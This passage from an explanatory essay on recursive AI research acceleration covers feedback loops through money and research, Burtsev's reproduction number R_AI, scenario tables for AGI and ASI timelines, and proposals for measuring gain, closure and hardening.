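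Cunningham and colleagues derive a second condition that includes the loop through money, but leave the estimate to later work. As a rough illustration, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If all of that growth came from the roughly 15 index points gained each year, each point would raise revenue by about 7 per cent. If compute purchases kept pace with revenue, and compute raised the index as much as efficiency does, the loop through money would have a strength of 0.07 × 6.5, or about 0.5. The loop through research has a strength of about 0.6 on the 9 per cent estimate. Together, the two loops would have a strength slightly above one, without counting the extra experiments that the money would also buy.

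The 0.5 is probably too high, because new customers would likely have come even if the models had not improved. Companies also pay for most of their research with investors' money, which depends on expectations about future models as well as on current ones. The loop is also slow, because data centres take time to build. Still, because of this loop, whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on whether one counts compute as an outside input.

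### How much do AI systems speed up research?

The response of research effort to capability, c, is the least certain of the three factors, and most of the evidence on it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This can't measure research progress, because nothing else in the data suggests that progress sped up eightfold. A more relevant measure is how often models beat human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

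Anthropic and OpenAI report that their newest models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, where a program can score every attempt, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. The models seldom solve complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce progress in spurts. Suppose a training run consists of two steps that need the same amount of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of ten would cut the whole run's compute by a factor of 1.8. Eliminating the step would only halve the run's compute, so progress would soon stall until AI could improve the other step too.

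A spurt can look like sustained acceleration for quite a while, and the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic could be a spurt. Suppose a new AI tool quadruples research effort once, on top of the usual growth. In Jones's formula, with both exponents at 0.7 and research effort tripling each year, algorithms then improve 2.6 times as fast as before.

| Time after the jump | Pace compared with before |
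|---|---|
| At once | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 1.15 times |

The tool would leave algorithms four times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but the pace would return to normal. A near-doubling that has lasted about a year could therefore come from either a single large gain in productivity or a self-sustaining loop. A self-sustaining loop would require AI systems to keep adding to research effort fast enough to offset the slowdown, even with staff and compute held fixed.

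A company could test this more directly than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their results, which would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, the companies' growing supply of AI labour will soon run short of compute for experiments, and each further gain in capability will add less to research than the last.

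## A reproduction number designed for AI research

Suppose an AI company makes a lucky discovery that puts it a month ahead of where it would otherwise be. Its feedback loop amplifies gains if its better AI systems then help it get two months ahead, and later four. The loop is too weak to do so if the lead shrinks to a week. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number for AI research, R_AI, that describes how a lead over the existing trend grows or shrinks, so nobody has to divide past progress into a share from AI and a share from staff and chips.

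### Capability, gain and hardening

Burtsev measures capability, x, by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. x is the average, over the tasks, of the natural logarithm of the starting cost divided by the current cost. Suppose three tasks each cost $1,000 at the start. One now costs $500, another $250, and the third still costs $1,000. The logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0, so x is 0.69, meaning the typical cost has halved. If costs fall to a third every year, x rises by 1.10 a year, so x rises linearly when improvement is exponential. The measure excludes any task that nobody could complete at the start, since it has no starting cost.

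In the model, capability rises at the speed

dx/dt = B × f(x) × exp(Φ)

B is the baseline productivity of research, which more staff or computing power would raise. The factor f(x) falls as the easy discoveries run out. The factor exp(Φ) is the boost that research gets from AI systems. It depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because a new model has to go through evaluation, training and deployment before it can help with the next one.

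Now suppose the tasks become 1 per cent cheaper. The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which this could speed up later research if nothing got lost on the way. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives the development pipeline. The hardening, σ, is the percentage by which research slows down because the remaining problems are harder. Burtsev's reproduction number is

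R_AI = χa/σ

If a is 2, χ is 0.6 and σ is 1, R_AI is 1.2. If reviewers could check so little of the AI systems' work that only 40 per cent of the gain remained, χ would be 0.4 and R_AI would be 0.8.

Closure differs from autonomy. A company can have a χ close to one even if people approve every change, as long as they do it quickly. If AI agents work alone but most of their results fail evaluation, χ can be low. Burtsev notes that χ may fall as research speeds up, because reviewers, experiments and secure computers can each become the bottleneck.

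R_AI has no units, and changing the base of the logarithm scales a and σ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Dropping the logarithm would change the result, however. If a company stays 10 per cent ahead of a trend that triples every year, its absolute lead also triples every year. Burtsev's threshold therefore applies to proportional leads.

### How a lead grows or fades

Write ξ for a small lead in x over the trend, and v for the speed at which the trend rises. A company that is ahead works on harder problems than it would otherwise have reached, which slows it by a proportion σξ. It also has better AI systems than it would otherwise have had, but only to the extent that it was already ahead at time t − τ. That speeds it up by a proportion χa times its lead at the time. Multiplying both effects by the speed v gives

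dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

If the lead grows like exp(λt), then ξ(t − τ) equals ξ(t) exp(−λτ). The lead cancels, as new cases did in the derivation of the Euler–Lotka equation, and since χa equals σR_AI,

λ + vσ = vσ R_AI exp(−λτ)

When R_AI is 1, the solution is λ = 0 and the lead stays constant. When R_AI is above 1, the right-hand side exceeds the left at λ = 0. Raising λ increases the left-hand side and reduces the right, so the two are equal at a positive λ and the lead grows. When R_AI is below 1, the lead shrinks.

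Doubling the research budget doubles B and therefore v. Because v multiplies both effects, the threshold doesn't move, but leads grow or fade faster. Burtsev adds that computing power can still change R_AI indirectly, for example if a shortage had kept AI systems' good ideas from being tested.

### The Euler–Lotka form of the threshold

Solving for R_AI gives

R_AI = (1 + λ/(vσ)) exp(λτ)

Both factors appear in epidemic models. The first is R for an exponentially distributed generation interval with mean 1/(vσ), and the second is R for a fixed interval of length τ. The discounts of independent delays multiply, so Burtsev's threshold is the Euler–Lotka equation for an exponential wait followed by a fixed delay. This is an interpretation of his model, since Burtsev derives the threshold from the mathematics of systems with delays and doesn't mention the Euler–Lotka equation.

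In this reading, a "case" is a small piece of lead. It has a constant chance of fading, vσ per year. While it lasts, it causes new pieces at a rate of vχa per year, each arriving after a delay of τ. A piece lasts 1/(vσ) years on average, so it causes an average of R_AI = χa/σ new ones. The mean generation interval is τ + 1/(vσ), which can be much longer than the development cycle τ.

Suppose vσ is 0.2 per year, τ is half a year and R_AI is 1.5. Then λ is 0.087 per year, and a lead takes about eight years to double. The mean generation interval is 5.5 years. Using the half-year cycle as the generation interval would give a reproduction number of exp(0.087 × 0.5), or 1.04, instead of 1.5.

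Burtsev concludes that AI research can cross the threshold without anyone noticing. In this example, a company 10 per cent ahead of its trend would be 10.9 per cent ahead a year later, compared with 9.8 per cent if R_AI were 0.9.

The table shows how much depends on vσ, the rate at which leads fade without feedback. R_AI is 1.5 and τ is half a year in every row.

| vσ per year | Mean interval | λ per year | Time for a lead to double |
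|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5 years | 0.09 | 8.0 years |
| 1.1 | 1.4 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 0.7 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| no limit | 0.5 years | 0.81 | 0.9 years |

The second row is what one gets if costs fall to a third every year and σ is 1. The last row is the limit for very fast research, where the exponential wait disappears and only the delay remains:

λ = ln(R_AI)/τ

This is the formula for equal generation intervals, R = exp(rT), solved for the growth rate. Adding researchers can then no longer make leads grow faster, and only a shorter development cycle can, which agrees with Ord's emphasis on the length of the loop.

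Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar expression in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, which models AI systems doing all the research. Each improvement helps only after a fixed deployment delay D. The counterpart of R_AI is a constant ratio, because gain and hardening never change. If the ratio is above one, the logarithm of capability eventually grows at the rate ln(R_AI)/D. With a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Capability itself then grows far faster than exponentially, but it does not reach a singularity at any value of the ratio.

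### A growing lead is different from growing capability

λ is the growth rate of the lead, while forecasters read the growth rate of the trend off a capability chart. Using the trend's growth rate as λ gives the wrong reproduction number. For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and x is its logarithm. With a half-year generation interval, the naive calculation from earlier sections gives an R of 1.73.

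In Burtsev's model, the same steady trend means that R_AI is 1 if outside inputs are constant. Each gain makes research harder by a proportion σ and boosts it by χa, so the two must be equal if the speed of research stays constant. A fixed delay doesn't change this. If R_AI is above 1, research meets the previous section's condition for self-sustaining acceleration, whereas an epidemic's R above 1 means that the epidemic grows.

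If outside inputs are growing, the same curve implies an even lower number. Suppose B grows at a rate s per year. The speed stays constant only if

s = vσ (1 − R_AI)

In the previous section's example, research effort tripled every year, AI systems contributed nothing, and both exponents in Jones's formula were 0.7. Then s and vσ were both 0.77 per year, and R_AI was zero.

| What drives a threefold yearly gain in efficiency | Reproduction number |
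|---|---|
| Naive calculation, half-year interval | 1.73 |
| Burtsev's model, constant outside inputs | 1 |
| Burtsev's model, s equal to half of vσ | 0.5 |
| Burtsev's model, s equal to vσ | 0 |

Solving the formula for s to find the speed gives v = (s/σ)/(1 − R_AI). Below the threshold, feedback therefore makes steady progress 1/(1 − R_AI) times as fast as outside inputs alone would. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures for their elasticity condition, which amounts to the same ratio, imply an R_AI of about 0.6. That would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. A rise in R_AI from zero to 0.47 would be enough for a 1.9-fold speed-up, the size METR estimated at Anthropic. As R_AI approaches 1, the eventual multiple grows without limit, but research takes longer and longer to reach it, so the speed of progress does not show when R_AI crosses 1.

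### Burtsev's scenarios

To illustrate the model, Burtsev sets capability x to 0 today and to 1 at the limit of the present research paradigm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at 0.8. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), so it doubles between now and AGI and grows without limit as x approaches 1. Closure rises from one half towards one, and τ is half a year. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to fit expert surveys with median dates of 2047 and 2050.

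Only the gain a differs between the rows. The peak values of R_AI follow from his formulas.

| Gain a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, R_AI never comes near 1, but feedback still makes AGI arrive more than two and a half years earlier and ASI about 22 years earlier. In the third row, R_AI exceeds 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI. A gain of 2.8 instead of 3 would keep R_AI just below 1 throughout, but the dates would change only a little because they depend smoothly on the gain. For predicting when AGI will arrive, how far R_AI is from 1 therefore matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

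In every scenario where R_AI exceeds 1, it later falls back below 1, because hardening eventually outgrows any fixed gain. Burtsev calls the period before this drop the recursive runway. A new architecture or training method could lengthen the runway by moving the limit, so research could go through several bursts of amplification, one per paradigm.

These dates rest on values that he chose to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he presents them as illustrations. The 24-year baseline is also doubtful. It is meant to describe progress without AI feedback, but it matches forecasts by experts who probably expected AI systems to help with research. Adding feedback to their forecasts would then count some of it twice.

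Burtsev also considers a shortage of physical computing power, which can delay the use of a capability without changing R_AI. He assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If supply is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it takes 15.6 years to reach the level ASI needs, whereas research alone would take 11.8 years in the scenario with a gain of 3. But the supply of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the same expansion would take a little over three years, so the compute shortage would not delay ASI.

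### Several laboratories at once

An improvement at one laboratory can help others through published methods, staff who change jobs, or shared tools. Burtsev describes this with a table of reproduction numbers. The entry for laboratories i and j is how much new lead one unit of lead at j causes at i, after allowing for hardening at i.

Suppose two laboratories each turn a unit of lead into 0.6 of a new one, which is below the threshold of 1. If each also gains 0.5 from a unit of lead at the other, a unit at both becomes 1.1 units at both in the next generation, so together they amplify their gains. The relevant number is the spectral radius of the table of these four numbers, which is the factor by which leads grow per generation once each laboratory's share of the total has settled.

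The exchange has to run in both directions. If one laboratory gains 0.9 from the other's lead but gives back only 0.1, the total transfer is unchanged, yet the spectral radius drops to 0.9 and leads fade.

Malaria works the same way. People normally catch it from mosquitoes, and mosquitoes from people, so neither species could sustain it alone. Bouros and colleagues derive a version of the Euler–Lotka equation for populations made up of several groups. Getting R from the growth rate then also requires knowing who meets whom and the distribution of generation intervals in each group. For AI research, that would mean knowing how much each laboratory learns from every other and how long that takes.

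Burtsev compares three hypothetical scenarios, each with three laboratories or blocs. In the first, secretive laboratories learn little from one another, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, an open community puts in 20 per cent less research effort, and every member is below the threshold on its own. In the third, competing blocs put in 20 per cent more effort but take a year to benefit from one another's advances.

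| Arrangement | Years to first AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Secretive laboratories | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open community | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The blocs reach AGI first because they work hardest, but the open community takes the least time to get from AGI to ASI. Burtsev chose these values to separate the mechanisms, and other values could change the order. The result about thresholds, however, doesn't depend on the chosen values. A regulator who examined each company separately could find every R_AI below 1 and miss amplification in the industry as a whole.

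### Why it is hard to watch a lead grow

An epidemiologist can count cases, but nobody can directly observe a lead, which is the difference between what a company achieved and what it would have achieved without some earlier gain. Comparing the company with a rival doesn't measure the lead either, because the rival may copy the discovery and close the gap even if R_AI is high at both.

The difference is also tiny at first. In the example with vσ of 0.2, suppose two companies each start the year 10 per cent ahead of trend, one with an R_AI of 1.5 and the other with 0.9. They would end the year about 0.07 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seventh of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

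One could instead wait for the whole trend to bend. Li and colleagues work out how long an ideal observer would need to tell whether improvements arrive at a constant rate or speed up with each one. This observer sees every improvement when it happens, knows the original pace, and may have at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. In their example, the counterpart of R_AI is 1.386, capability at first doubles about every 4.5 months, and there is no delay, so the model ends in a singularity.

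The observer can detect acceleration sooner from many small improvements than from a few large ones. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine, which take 17.3 months on average, leaving an average of only 1.7 months before the singularity. If each adds 1 per cent, the observer needs 130, but they take only 6.6 months, leaving about ten months.

The wait is much longer for ratios closer to the threshold. By the same formula, a ratio of 1.05 would require about 30 doublings, or roughly seven years. Real observers would need even longer, because they see releases and benchmark scores instead of every improvement, and they don't know the original pace exactly. Li and colleagues stress that their figures illustrate the theorems and don't forecast AI development.

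### Measuring the parts

Because we can infer so little from the curve, Burtsev proposes measuring the parts of R_AI directly. He lists the effect of AI capability on later research, the fraction of gains that reaches successor systems, the length of the development cycle, research productivity per unit of resources, hardening, and transfers between organisations. He accepts that existing evidence doesn't separately identify gain, closure or hardening. He also assumes the half-year delay τ, which he calls plausible.

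The cycle length τ, which companies could report from their own records, matters least for the threshold because it affects how fast a lead grows but not whether it grows.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one ingredient of the gain, how well AI systems design experiments. Each system proposes experiments on eight research problems and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments on a single graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts did the same task with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as this standard to reach a given score, a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

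This allows a rough estimate of a. Doubling every three months is 16-fold growth a year, which has a natural logarithm of 2.77. The Epoch index's rise over a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, which has a natural logarithm of 2.3. If the multiplier applied to all research, a would be 2.77/2.3, or about 1.2. The margin of error for the doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months, gives a range of 0.7 to 2.1 for a. With a hardening of 1 and nothing lost in the pipeline, R_AI could be on either side of the threshold.

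Even this wide range is probably too optimistic. Research involves more than designing experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Until recently, human experts were also better than the models, so a company gained little when the models' designs improved. Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's measures, the final score regardless of computing time, shows no acceleration and has doubled only every 14.6 months.

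A randomised trial inside a company would measure the gain more directly. Cunningham and colleagues call for one that tests how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. The company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, and compare their progress. But research output varies a lot between teams. If its standard deviation is half the average, distinguishing a 15 per cent gain from none takes about 170 teams in each group, by the usual statistical standards. Comparing against a much older model would make the effect larger, so the trial could be smaller, but it would measure the average gain over many model generations instead of the gain from the current one.

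Closure is harder to estimate because companies report how much work AI does, but not how much of that work contributes to the next model. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If human time were the only limit and AI did its share instantly, this would speed up research by about 35 per cent. The speedup could be much smaller if people spend the time they save checking the results.

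Li and colleagues give an example from mathematics of the gap between output and usable results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, and a day later withdrew three because of a sign error. A company could measure this gap in its own research by tracking which AI-generated improvements are kept in the final training run and how much of their original benefit remains.

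Hardening may be the most difficult to measure, because Burtsev defines it with AI assistance held fixed. A company would have to keep some researchers on old tools long enough to see their progress slow, while competitors used the newest ones. Economists can use data from before AI systems helped much, but those data describe an earlier research paradigm, and a new one may have reset the difficulty. Li and colleagues quote an estimate of the ratio of returns to difficulty for research that AI has fully automated, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

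Errors in a, χ and σ also combine. If a company knew each to within 20 per cent, and the errors were independent, its estimate of R_AI would be uncertain by about 35 per cent. An estimate of 1.2 would be compatible with true values from about 0.8 to 1.6.
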